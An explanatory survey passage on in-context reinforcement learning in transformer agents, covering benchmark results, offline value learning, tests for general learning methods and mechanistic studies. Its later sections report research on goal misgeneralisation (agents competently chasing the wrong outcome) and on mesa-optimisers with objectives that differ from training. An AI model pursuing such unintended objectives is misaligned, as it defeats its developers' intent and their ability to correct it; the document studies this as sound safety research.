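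The researchers scored the agent on a scale where random behaviour gets 0% and the skilled agent gets 100%. They first tested it on new tasks with 2,500 steps of demonstrations in its context. It scored 102% on driving, 100% on control problems, 92% on building climate, and 78% on managing energy use in groups of buildings. It also scored 63% higher than the original Vintix on new tasks in the Meta-World robot-arm benchmark, and 17% higher on new tasks with simulated robot hands.

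A test with demonstrations measures imitation more than learning from reward. Polubarov and colleagues also tested the agent on the same 46 tasks with an empty context. It did about as well as it had with demonstrations in eight of the ten domains, but worse on Meta-World and the robot hands. They conclude that the agent's ability to explore is still limited.

A high score without demonstrations could also mean that a new task was similar enough to the training tasks for the agent to need little adaptation. In four domains, the agent was close to the skilled agent's level on its first attempt at the training tasks. All the new tasks also came from domains in the training data. Vintix II has separate input and output networks for each format of observations and actions, so it can't control a system with an unfamiliar format.

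The researchers found that the agent chose from a narrower range of actions as they added demonstrations, and they describe this as consistent with posterior sampling. This is weak evidence for posterior sampling, because most methods that become more certain with experience would show the same pattern, including the transformers that failed Chen and colleagues' tests.

### Learning values from recordings

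AD needs recordings of agents that improve, and DPT needs someone to supply the best actions. Many recordings show no improvement and don't come with the best actions. If the recorded agent acted at random, a transformer trained to predict its next action learns to act at random. But the recorded rewards still show which actions worked.

Researchers have therefore trained transformers to estimate the value of each action, with targets such as

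y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(h′, a′)

This resembles the critic's target for agents that learn by interacting, except that it assumes the next action is the best one rather than the one the agent takes. The transformer then chooses the action with the highest estimated value, or trains a policy to favour such actions.

Value targets can combine parts of different recordings. Suppose one agent walked from the start to a junction and then into a dead end, while another came from elsewhere, passed the same junction and reached the goal. Neither recording shows a full route from the start to the goal, but the second raises the estimated value of the junction, which in turn raises the value of walking there from the start. Training a transformer to predict actions provides no comparable mechanism for combining the two routes.

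The target uses the highest estimate, which may be an overestimate for an action missing from the recordings. An agent that interacts with the task would try the action and correct the estimate, but an agent that trains only on recordings can't. Two common safeguards are conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimates for unrecorded actions, and implicit Q-learning (IQL), which builds its targets from recorded actions only.

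Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2025), in *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL*, compared these methods with AD using the same transformer design and over 150 datasets. On new tasks in the dark grids, CQL's average performance was 28.8% higher than AD's, IQL's was 23.7% higher, and that of the method without a safeguard was 16.6% higher. In XLand-MiniGrid, the open alternative to AdA's simulator, AD's average return on the last attempt was 0.21, while the other three methods scored between 0.39 and 0.45. Each method trained on 1% of the original dataset.

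The advantage was especially clear with poor data. With only the first third of each learning history, AD did badly and value targets did much better. With only the last third, in which the agents were already competent, AD was often competitive. Shuffling the attempts destroys the gradual improvement that AD relies on, and value targets usually did better in that case too. But in continuous robot-control tasks, a method without a safeguard did worse than AD.

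*Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines value targets with a world model, a network that predicts rewards and the next state. The world model condenses past experience into a short description of the task. Removing each part separately shows how much it contributed. The tasks were moving a robot arm to a target, running at a target speed and walking in a target direction. Higher scores are better, so a negative score is better the closer it is to zero.

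| Version | Arm | Speed | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part (DPT) | 737 | −78 | 591 |
| World model only | 752 | −64 | 784 |
| Value targets only | 792 | −56 | 694 |
| Both | 807 | −35 | 813 |

Value targets helped in all three tasks, but in the direction task the world model helped more. When trained on recordings that contained no optimal behaviour, DPT and the version without value targets never exceeded the best return in the data. The full method did, as one would expect if it was combining parts of different recordings.

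In *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested how much value targets depend on context. In Dark Room, their transformer earned an average reward of 14.5 after training on recordings of random behaviour and 18.3 after training on expert recordings. Without the history in its context, it earned less than 0.4 in both cases. Value targets evidently don't replace in-context adaptation, since the transformer still has to locate the goal.

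The method also has trouble when rewards are very rare. In Dark Key-to-Door with expert recordings, training on actions worked better than training on value targets. In separate bandit experiments, Lin and colleagues found that their transformer still sometimes overestimated the value of actions missing from the data, and adding CQL's penalty did not reliably help.

### How the data affect reward-seeking

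In AD, the transformer is trained to predict accurately, but it behaves as if it were seeking reward because the agents it learned to predict were seeking reward. Whether a transformer trained by prediction will explore or improve at obtaining reward therefore depends partly on whose behaviour it learned to predict.

For the same reason, a transformer can copy a learner's failures. If the recorded agents always pulled a safe arm and never found a better one, as RL² often did in Norman and Clune's experiments, an accurate imitator would do the same. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* calls the distribution of histories the critical design variable for AD. In AD's experiments, for example, removing nine out of ten attempts from the recordings changed how fast the transformer learned, even though its objective stayed the same.

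Value targets make the quality of the recorded behaviour less important, because the transformer doesn't have to copy it. But the recordings must include the useful actions and their rewards. Random behaviour may provide these in a small grid, where an agent can reach the goal by chance. In a task that requires many correct actions in a row, random recordings might contain no successes, and the transformer would have no reward to learn from.

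## Checking whether the agent has learned a general method

An agent can improve on every task in a test without having a general learning method. If the tasks have enough in common, a short rule that works only on them may do as well as a general method. Researchers can check whether the agent is using such a rule by testing it on tasks where the rule fails, or by examining what the network computes.

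### A simple rule for Dark Room

The tasks in Dark Room differ only in which of the 81 cells is the goal. An agent could do well by wandering until its memory contains a reward, then going back to the cell where it got the reward. After one success, it has nothing more to learn about the task, so it doesn't have to estimate values, plan, or weigh exploration against reward. AD's success in Dark Room is therefore weak evidence that its transformer learned a reinforcement-learning algorithm, even though it was trained to imitate one.

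AD's smooth learning curves could still come from the simple rule, because Laskin and colleagues averaged their results over 100 runs. Suppose every run follows the rule, and wandering finds the goal on 20% of attempts. Then 20% of runs succeed on the first attempt, 36% on the second, 49% on the third and 89% on the tenth. The average rises gradually even though each run goes from failure to lasting success in a single attempt, so individual runs would be more informative than the average.

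The failure of expert distillation doesn't rule out the possibility that the agent learned only the simple rule either. Only AD's recordings show agents failing and searching, and a transformer could learn the rule from them. Laskin and colleagues also found that AD attends to several earlier attempts when it chooses an action, but an agent following the rule would also need to look at earlier attempts.

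Two of AD's other tests are harder to explain this way. In the bandit with reversed odds, one reward doesn't identify the best arm, because worse arms sometimes give a reward too. A habit of favouring the odd-numbered arms would also fail. AD nearly matched UCB, so it was evidently comparing the arms by their rewards in its context. This is good evidence that AD learned a sound method for bandits. But an agent can solve a bandit by keeping a tally for each arm, without working out which of many earlier moves led to a reward. The test also used the same number of arms and pulls as training.

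In Dark Key-to-Door, most of the possible tasks were missing from the training data, so AD can't have memorised a route for each one. But it could solve the new ones with a two-step rule: go to the cell that gave the first reward, then to the cell that gave the second. The new tasks also only paired familiar key and door positions in new ways. If the roughly 2,000 training tasks were drawn at random, each cell would have held the key about 25 times and the door about 25 times.

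If an agent trained to find hidden goals could also learn a different kind of task, such as working out which objects to collect before a box will open, that would be much stronger evidence that it had learned a general method. AD's experiments did not test this.

### How many training tasks AD needed

Laskin and colleagues also trained AD on different numbers of Dark Key-to-Door tasks, then tested every version on the same new tasks for 300 attempts. The middle column below is an estimate of how many of the 81 cells would have held the key at least once, assuming random placement.

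| Training tasks | Cells that held the key | Result on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | No improvement |
| 18 | 20% | No improvement |
| 37 | 37% | Some improvement, poor overall |
| 151 | 85% | Some improvement, poor overall |
| 1,212 | Nearly all | Among the best |
| 2,424 | Nearly all | Among the best |

One explanation is that a transformer can memorise a small number of tasks, and learns a shared method only when there are too many to memorise. Another is that AD needs practice with each position. Seeing each position once is probably not enough, since AD still did poorly with 151 tasks, which would cover most of the cells.

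A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by still training on many tasks but never putting a key or door in one corner of the grid. An agent that had learned to return to rewarded cells in general should also return to a rewarded cell in that corner. The same question arises with AdA, whose 1,000 test tasks combine familiar objects and relations in new ways.

### Designing tests that a simple rule fails

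A good way to start is to write down the simplest rule that would pass the existing test, then change the task so that this rule fails but a better learner could still succeed. Here are some possible changes to tasks discussed earlier.

| Task | Simple rule that passes | Change that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | Return to the last rewarded cell | Move the goal to the opposite side after each success |
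| Dark Key-to-Door | Visit the two rewarded cells in order | Swap the key and the door on every other attempt |
| Wrong Pair Disappears | Try each pair, then repeat the one that worked | Make a different pair work after each success, in a fixed order |

It also helps to check first that the agent uses its memory at all. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* proposes giving an agent the same observation with different histories. The agent's actions should change in a way that earns more reward in the task that produced each history. In Dark Room, for example, the agent could start in the centre twice, once with a history in which the reward was in the top left and once with a history in which it was in the bottom right. Passing this check would rule out a single fixed behaviour, but an agent following the simple rule would also pass.

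A more demanding test changes the task partway through a lifetime, so that some of what the agent remembers is no longer true. In most tests on new tasks, each task stays the same for as long as the agent's memory lasts. According to the survey, if a signal announces the change, the agent may only have to follow the signal, and if the researchers clear the agent's memory when the task changes, it never has to deal with outdated information.

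Suppose the goal in Dark Room moves after the tenth attempt. An agent that follows the simple rule keeps going back to the old cell. If its memory holds four attempts, the old reward drops out after about four failures, and the agent then starts to wander again and may find the new goal. An agent that treats failure as evidence would start searching after the first one. Both can recover, so researchers need to measure how long recovery takes. The survey defines recovery time as the smallest k for which

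J(k) + … + J(k + w − 1) ≥ α [J\*(k) + … + J\*(k + w − 1)]

Here J(k) is the agent's score k attempts after the change, J\*(k) is the best possible score, w is the number of attempts to average over, and α is a chosen fraction, such as 0.9.

An average score over the whole lifetime would hide an agent's failure after a change. An agent that scores 0.75 on each of 20 attempts has the same average as one that scores 1 on the 15 attempts before a change and 0 on the five after it.

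An agent could pass this test by ignoring everything but its latest experience. The survey therefore recommends adding a case in which old memories become useful again. If the goal moves from one cell to another and back, an agent that remembers the first cell can check it early instead of searching the whole grid again. Other tests could keep the goal in the same place but change what the actions do, for example by swapping left and right, so that a memorised sequence of moves no longer reaches the goal.

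Researchers can also run the agent for longer than it ran in training. AdA kept improving well past the number of attempts it had trained on, while RL² got worse in its mazes.

These tests can also be unfair to an agent whose goals never moved in training, because it had good reason to treat them as fixed. Even a Bayes-optimal agent for those training tasks would give a moving goal zero probability. Once the goal moved, the agent's history would be impossible in every task it considered, and Bayes' rule would give no answer. Failure would therefore show only that the agent's method doesn't extend to moving goals. It would be fairer to train the agent on some kinds of change and test it on others.

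### How attention can carry out a learning step

Tests of behaviour can't distinguish between methods that choose the same actions, so researchers have also studied which learning algorithms a transformer could run internally. Much of this work concerns temporal-difference (TD) learning, a standard way to estimate the value v(s) of each state s. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, TD learning computes the same kind of error that AdA's curriculum uses to choose tasks,

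δ = r + γv(s′) − v(s)

and changes v(s) by a fraction of δ.

A training program usually uses temporal difference errors to change a network's weights. *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) showed that a transformer with suitable fixed weights can instead update value estimates as it processes its context, with each layer making one update.

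The version that Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, use is the easiest to follow. The transformer's input has one column for each remembered step and another for the current estimates:

step j: (xⱼ, γxⱼ₊₁, rⱼ, 0)

estimates: (0, 0, 1, w)

In the simplest case, w lists the estimated value of every state, and xⱼ is a list with a 1 for the state at step j and a 0 for every other state. The reward rⱼ is the one that follows that state. The weights turn the estimates column into the query (−w, w, 1, 0). Its dot product with the column for step j is

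rⱼ + γ w·xⱼ₊₁ − w·xⱼ

which is the TD error for that step. The attention score is therefore the error δⱼ. The value vector is αxⱼ, which picks out the entry of w to change. The attention step multiplies each value vector by its score and adds the average to w:

w ← w + (α/n) Σⱼ δⱼxⱼ

Here n is the number of remembered steps and α controls the size of the update. This design uses linear attention, which leaves out softmax. Softmax would turn every score into a positive share, but a TD error can be negative.

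Suppose an agent has once gone through three states, A, B and C, and received a reward of 1 on leaving C, where the task ended. Let γ be 0.9 and α/n be 0.5, with all estimates starting at 0. The first update finds an error only at C and raises its value to 0.5. In the second, the errors are

A: 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0

B: 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45

C: 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5

so B rises by 0.225 and C by 0.25.

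| Updates | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| True value | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Each update spreads the effect of the reward back by one state, so A's estimate stays at zero until the third update. If each layer does one update, a network with few layers can spread the effect back only a few states. Xie and colleagues avoid this limit by having a single layer write its new estimates as an extra column and then run again, much as a language model writes out a chain of thought.

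### What the proofs of May 2026 add

Xie and colleagues proved that the error in these estimates shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each update, until it reaches a floor that depends on how much experience is in the context. They also proved that their weights minimise a loss based on TD errors, which is one reason training might find them. Both results assume linear attention and an input already arranged in the right columns.

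In *Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the transformer uses ordinary softmax attention. In this design the attention scores measure how similar two states are, and the TD errors are in the vectors that attention mixes, where they can be negative. The update is

v(s) ← v(s) + Σⱼ K(sⱼ, s) δⱼ

where K(sⱼ, s) is the share of attention that state s gives to the step that began in sⱼ. The researchers set the weights of a 15-layer transformer by hand and tested it on 300 random tasks. Its estimates became more accurate as the context got longer.

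The shares cause some interference because an error in one state also changes the estimates for similar states. The proof that the estimates converge therefore requires each state to give more than (1 + γ)/2 of its attention to visits to that same state, which is 95% when γ is 0.9 and 99.5% when it is 0.99. It also requires the context to include a visit to every state. These conditions are reasonable for a small chain, but an agent with camera input may never receive exactly the same image twice.

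The researchers also proved that these weights minimise a training loss, but only in the limit as first the context length and then the number of layers go to infinity. For a finite network, one term in their bound on the loss is proportional to L(2 + γ)²ᴸ/n, where L is the number of layers. When γ is 0.9, this is about 1,800/n for three layers and 10¹⁵/n for 15. The true loss may be far smaller, but the bound guarantees little for a deep network with a context of realistic length.

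The training experiment is more encouraging. It used a transformer that applies the same weights three times, with some weights fixed so that it couldn't overwrite its input. As TD learning requires, the learned weights were positive for the reward and the next state's value, and negative for the current state's value.

An agent also has to choose better actions, which neither of these proofs covers. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) extends the approach to SARSA, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. One layer of linear attention reads 20 steps of experience and outputs improved estimates. To collect the next 20 steps, software outside the network usually picks the action with the highest estimate and sometimes picks a random one. Liang and Lai also proved a similar result for actor-critic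 learning.

Liang and Lai trained the layer on 5,000 random tasks, each with nine states and four actions, to copy the updates that a SARSA program makes. The weights it learned matched the ones in their proof. On 100 new random tasks, its returns stayed close to those of the SARSA program. With its weights frozen, the same layer also found the shortest safe path in a grid with a cliff, a kind of task it had not trained on. This is good evidence of a general method, since a rule specific to the random tasks would probably fail in the grid. But because the researchers trained the layer to copy SARSA, the result doesn't show that a network trained on reward would discover it.

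The proof that training succeeds applies only when the weights start close to a solution, and it treats training as a continuous process without random noise. In experiments with a single softmax attention head, the network did not match the SARSA program. In the actor-critic version, the input has to include a precomputed quantity that indicates how to change the policy. When Liang and Lai supplied the raw features instead, the network no longer learned the exact update.

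### What a trained network does

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, examined transformers that had not been trained to copy a learning algorithm. They used DPT's method, which trains a network to predict the best action from recorded experience. Their network had three layers and used vectors of 512 numbers. One set of tasks used a five-by-five grid with a hidden reward, and the other used tree-shaped mazes, with up to 127 positions in the test maze. The network received each position as a random list of numbers. The test tasks used new lists, so it couldn't recognise places from training.

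In the grid, the network came close to the maximum return after the reward had appeared just once in its context. It did better than Q-learning agents trained on the same experience. When the recorded route was roundabout, it took a shortcut in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random choices. These shortcuts often went through cells that weren't in its context, so the network was doing more than repeating a route that had worked.

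The researchers first looked for value estimates in the network's vectors. In the grid, they could decode something like a value, but it matched the straight-line distance to the goal better than the number of moves needed. In the tree mazes, they could decode values reliably only within two or three steps of the reward, which isn't enough to guide an agent from further away.

Next they tested whether the network plans a route when it has to act. If it does, it should use its memories of the positions along the way. But its choice depended most on memories of positions near the goal and near where it was. When the researchers blocked attention to the positions in between, the network could still choose correctly.

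The network seems to have learned a different method for each set of tasks. In the grid, it works out where each cell lies on a map, calculates the direction from its position to the goal, and moves that way. In the tree mazes, it moves towards the root unless it is on the path from the root to the reward. This is a good default because moving away from the root is best in only six of the 127 positions. The network recognises those six by marking the memories that lie on the path.

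Much of this computation takes place in the vectors for the memories, and the network looks up the results when it has to act. For example, when the researchers limited attention in the tree-maze network's last layer to memories that involve the current position, the output didn't change, because those memories already encoded which way to go.

These methods are more sophisticated than returning to the last reward, but they depend on the layout of the training tasks. Moving toward the goal works in an open grid but would probably fail if a wall stood in the way. Knowing the mechanism therefore suggests adding a wall as a test of the kind described earlier, which would be hard to think of from the network's scores alone.

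Fang and Rajan's results may not apply to agents trained on reward, because their network learned from the best actions and a separate program did all the exploring. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues had earlier trained an LSTM on reward, and its behaviour led them to suggest that it was planning with a model of the task. Fang and Rajan accept that other settings may produce this kind of planning.

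### How the reward changes the method

*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, October 2026) studies transformers trained on reward. The agent has to identify a hidden answer. It can consult tools that give uncertain evidence, and it can answer at any time, but each use of a tool reduces the reward for a correct answer. The tasks are small enough for a program to calculate the best policy exactly.

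The researchers compared the trained networks with four known policies. All four update their beliefs in the same way but choose actions differently:

- full planning considers every tool call that remains
- one-step planning considers only the value of the next call
- entropy reduction picks the call that reduces uncertainty most
- open-loop planning decides on its calls without allowing for what the results will be

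The policies often choose the same action, so the researchers searched for histories where the policies disagree and fixed this set before examining the networks. In the two-armed example with six attempts left, an agent that plans over all six tries B, while an agent that plans only two attempts ahead picks A. After a pull of B, both agents make the same choices, so only histories without a pull of B can distinguish them.

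The distance between two policies is the average, over the chosen histories, of

½ Σₐ |π(a | h) − μ(a | h)|

where π and μ are the two policies' action probabilities. If one policy chooses between two actions with probabilities of 70% and 30% and the other with 50% each, the distance is 0.2. When every pair of known policies is at least Δ apart and the network is within ε of one of them, that one must be the closest if Δ is greater than 2ε.

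Networks rewarded only for the final outcome were closest to full planning, while networks rewarded for the immediate progress each tool call made were closest to one-step planning. Wu and colleagues then gradually increased the weight of later progress in each call's reward from 0 to 1. The networks switched from mostly agreeing with one-step planning to mostly agreeing with full planning when this weight was between 0.5 and 0.7.

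Rewarding intermediate steps doesn't always lead networks away from full planning. They stayed close to it when the researchers designed intermediate rewards that didn't change which actions were best overall. The researchers could decode the networks' beliefs about the answer roughly equally well under each kind of reward, so the reward apparently affected how the networks chose actions more than how they interpreted the evidence.

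A language model with 1.5 billion weights, fine-tuned on the same tasks described in words, showed a similar pattern. The pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the descriptions. When they shuffled the descriptions of the tools, the model's returns collapsed, so it was evidently using the content of those descriptions.

The comparison can show which of the four policies is closest to the agents' behaviour, but some other policy might be closer. Even an exact match wouldn't prove that the network performs the same calculation as the policy. The agents also had an easier problem than AdA, because their prompt included each tool's reliability, so they didn't have to discover it.

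### From small networks to AdA

Wu and colleagues proved that a transformer with enough layers can approximate any algorithm that makes a fixed number of decisions, as long as the algorithm's calculations are smooth enough. This result applies equally to narrow and general learning methods, so it doesn't help to identify what AdA learned.

Training can also produce a method that works only over limited periods. Wu and colleagues trained transformers to copy full planning, UCB and Q-learning, and the networks matched all three closely. But the copy of Q-learning got worse by more than the other two over periods longer than those in training.

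The networks in these studies are also much simpler than AdA. Liang and Lai's SARSA layer has about 24,000 weights and Fang and Rajan's transformer has roughly nine million, while the transformer in the main single-player AdA agent has 169 million. AdA also has to interpret images, collect its own experience and control a body, and it began training with a teacher. Several internal methods could produce its scores.

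To test whether AdA uses TD learning in context, researchers could give the frozen network a recorded history, change one reward in it, and measure how its value estimates change. If AdA does use TD learning, the estimates should change in proportion to the prediction error, and the change should spread back through the states that led to the reward. Merely finding value estimates inside AdA would be less informative, because it is trained to predict them. Blocking attention to particular memories, as Fang and Rajan did, would show which ones AdA's next action depends on. Researchers outside DeepMind would probably have to start with an open system such as AMAGO.

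## Checking whether the agent pursues a goal

The claim that AdA's goal in Wrong Pair Disappears is to hold a black cube could mean three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

An agent pursues a goal flexibly if it reaches the same outcome in different ways and adjusts when circumstances change. A researcher can test for this without inspecting the agent's internals, for example by blocking its usual route or moving the target.

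Internal search means the network represents an outcome, compares ways of reaching it and picks a good one. Behaviour alone can't establish this, because a large set of habits might produce the same actions. A researcher has to find the representation of the outcome inside the network and show that changing it redirects the agent.

A reward-seeking agent aims at reward itself, and pursues other outcomes only because they bring reward. Testing for this requires a situation where the agent must choose between reward and an outcome that usually brings it.

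### What AdA's behaviour shows

AdA receives its goal as six numbers. One indicates whether the goal is negated, one gives the relation, and four give the shapes and colours of the two things it relates.

The agent's behaviour is good evidence that it pursues a goal flexibly. It tries different combinations of objects, recovers after an attempt in which it destroyed something it needed, and later takes shorter routes. The same network also pursues different outcomes when the goal code changes.

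This flexibility has limits. In the task with two paths, AdA tended to go left even when its goal was the yellow cube on the right. According to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the cube is visible at the start but out of sight at the fork, so AdA may have forgotten where it was or fallen back on a habit. Some of the other hand-made tasks penalise habits more directly. In Push, Don't Lift, lifting an object destroys it, although the vast majority of XLand tasks require lifting. In Don't Peek, the player earns reward from the start but destroys any object it looks at, so the best policy is to look at the sky. Success on these tasks is better evidence that an agent pursues its goal flexibly than success on a task where its usual behaviour is enough.

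There is much less evidence about internal search. AdA's learned model looks only four steps ahead, which is about half a second, while an attempt lasts at least ten seconds. AdA also samples its actions from the policy's probabilities instead of using this model to compare long plans. But the published scores and descriptions of behaviour can't rule out that the transformer plans within its layers.

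The results don't show whether the agent aims at the stated goal or at reward. XLand gives reward if and only if the goal holds, so either aim would give the agent the same reasons to act in every task.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong outcome

An agent can flexibly pursue an outcome that its developers didn't intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gives a reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents usually ignored it and ran to the end. This failure, called goal misgeneralisation, occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to reach the wrong outcome.

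An agent can collect many coins without pursuing them, so the number it collects can be misleading. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether their agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right. They made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through all 114 times it reached it. Yet the agent's critic gave the highest value to positions beside the wall, and the coin's presence made no noticeable difference to its estimates. The policy and the critic were trained on the same reward but favoured different outcomes, so a researcher can't safely infer an agent's goal from its value estimates.

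Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. AdA's training varied the goals, objects and terrain far more than this, so a crude rule like "move right" would have earned little reward. But the link between the goal code and the reward never varied, so training did not determine which one AdA would follow if the two conflicted.

Short training episodes can also produce the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained agents to collect apples in a grid while avoiding monsters. Agents could also pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact but bring no reward. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, so shields were useful. In test episodes of 200 steps, these agents kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on episodes of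 100 steps didn't have this problem.

Shah and colleagues say an agent has a goal when its behaviour performs some task well, whether or not the network represents or desires that goal. They designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples show that it can happen but not how often.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Langosco and colleagues used a method that scores how goal-directed a path looks. It compares two explanations of the path τ: either the agent was trying to reach some square in a grid, or it was following a fixed rule with no target. The probabilities of the path under these explanations are

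p(τ | agent) = Σ_R p(τ | R) p(R)

p(τ | device) = Σ_d p(τ | d) p(d)

where R ranges over possible targets and d over possible rules. If the two explanations are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the path is goal-directed is

p(τ | agent) / [p(τ | agent) + p(τ | device)]

When the researchers moved the target, a path to its old location scored 0.9999, the same as a path to the correct location. A policy that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed scored 0.07. The method therefore distinguishes an agent that pursues the wrong outcome from one that has lost its skill. However, it needs a list of possible goals with a probability for each, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

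A more recent and narrower method tests whether a network's choices are closer to full planning or to one-step planning. Wu, Wang and Yao used it in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (October 2026), the paper on tool use discussed in the previous section. Like the score for paths, it depends on behaviour, so it can't show that the network searches internally.

### The dispute over learned optimisers

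*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definition of internal search. It calls a system an optimiser if the system searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer, not the cap itself, did the searching.

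A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches for good weights. Hubinger and colleagues call a network it produces a mesa-optimiser if the network is also an optimiser. The network's objective may differ from the one used in training. For example, suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching doors, and all the doors in training are red. It might learn to search for routes to doors or for routes to red things, and the difference would show only when it met a blue door.

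Researchers disagree about whether agents like RL² do learned optimization. An essay from the AI company Conjecture, *why almost every rl agent does learned optimization*, argues that they do, because the network has learned to run a reinforcement-learning algorithm in its internal activity. It also argues that planning will probably emerge in larger systems of this kind.

Critics reply that this makes the category too broad. When the observation doesn't reveal everything about a task, a good policy has to respond to what it discovers. If that counts as search, every policy that learns quickly is a mesa-optimiser, and finding one is unsurprising. An agent could learn to do fairly well on a bandit without comparing plans, by usually pulling the arm that gave the most reward in the last ten pulls and occasionally trying another.

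The attention layer that performs TD learning is a borderline case of an optimiser. Each pass makes its value estimates more accurate, so it loosely optimises them, but it applies a fixed update and doesn't generate alternative plans to compare. Much of the safety concern is about networks that choose actions by their consequences in the world, so what a network searches for, and over what alternatives, matters more than whether it counts as an optimiser.

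One way to test whether AdA pursues a goal is to change its internal representation of that goal. If AdA represents a black cube as its target and searches for ways to get one, replacing that representation with one for a yellow sphere should make it work towards the sphere, even when that requires an unfamiliar route. Redirecting AdA by changing the goal code in its input would be weaker evidence, because the network might have a separate set of learned responses for each code.

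Finding new routes doesn't prove that an agent is searching. Fang and Rajan's network took shortcuts, apparently without planning a route through the positions along the way. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for an agent to have a coherent objective.

### What a capable agent must know about its world

An agent that plans needs some model of what its actions will do. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have such a model, whatever its architecture or training. Researchers use the term "world model" for many things, including video generators and simulators (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). In the theorem, it means an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads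 to a given next state.

Suppose an agent can carry out goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. A researcher can then work out P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.24 for n = 11, 0.07 for n = 101 and 0.02 for n = 1,001. An agent that succeeds at longer goals must therefore have more accurate information about its world.

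The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.6. A researcher could tell the agent to press it 100 times, and to use its first move to choose whether its goal is for the door to open at most 30 times or more than 30 times. A competent agent would choose more than 30, because that result is more likely. The researcher could then raise the threshold from 30 until the agent's choice switched, and so find that the door opens about 60 times in 100.

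Richens and colleagues also proved that this doesn't work for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because such an agent can act perfectly without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered fairly accurate probabilities from an agent that was good at long goals on average, even though it failed completely at some of them.

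The original theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state of the world, which AdA doesn't. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes this assumption and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to reconstruct a model. These results are still hard to apply to AdA. An XLand goal consists of a single relation, such as holding a cube, so a researcher can't give AdA a choice between two long sequences. The rules also differ between tasks, so AdA would have to store much of any model in its memory.

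The theorem shows that an agent's policy contains information about the world, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. It also can't show whether the agent seeks reward, since the agent would need to know how the world works either way.

### Whether reward becomes the aim

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that training on reward need not produce an agent that wants reward. When an action brings reward, training strengthens the computations that led to the action. Suppose a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin. Its first successes probably come from computations that recognise rubbish and pick it up, so training strengthens those. It would strengthen computations about reward only if they were already influencing what the robot did.

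One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should favour agents that seek reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets a reward exactly when rubbish goes into the bin, an agent that aims to put rubbish in the bin does as well as one that aims at reward. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success without making people care most about spreading their genes.

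Turner's argument is less secure for AdA than for a rubbish-collecting robot. Turner later limited it to training methods that don't use a learned model, and AdA's method uses one. Turner also accepts that training on many different tasks might strengthen computations about reward, because they would be useful in every task, while a skill such as picking up rubbish would help in only some. AdA trained on a huge range of tasks with reward as an input.

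Agents trained over whole lifetimes learn to use the reward they receive as input. Wang and colleagues' bandit agents did no better than chance without it. But an agent can use reward as information without aiming for it, just as a student can use marks to find out which answers were right without caring about the marks.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that ignored its reward when it should have used it. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, and it could observe a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner often showed it the correct order. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it despite repeated penalties and did far worse than a random policy.

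This is evidence that the agent does not seek reward, but there is another possible explanation. The partner had never been wrong in training, so the agent may never have learned that a penalty is a reason to stop following it. A fair test must therefore check that the agent can learn from reward.

### Setting the stated goal against the reward

A researcher could run such a test in XLand, or in XLand-MiniGrid if the agent could see its goal. The agent would train as usual, receiving reward whenever the stated goal held. Once the researcher froze the agent's weights, reward would be just a number in its input, which the researcher could change.

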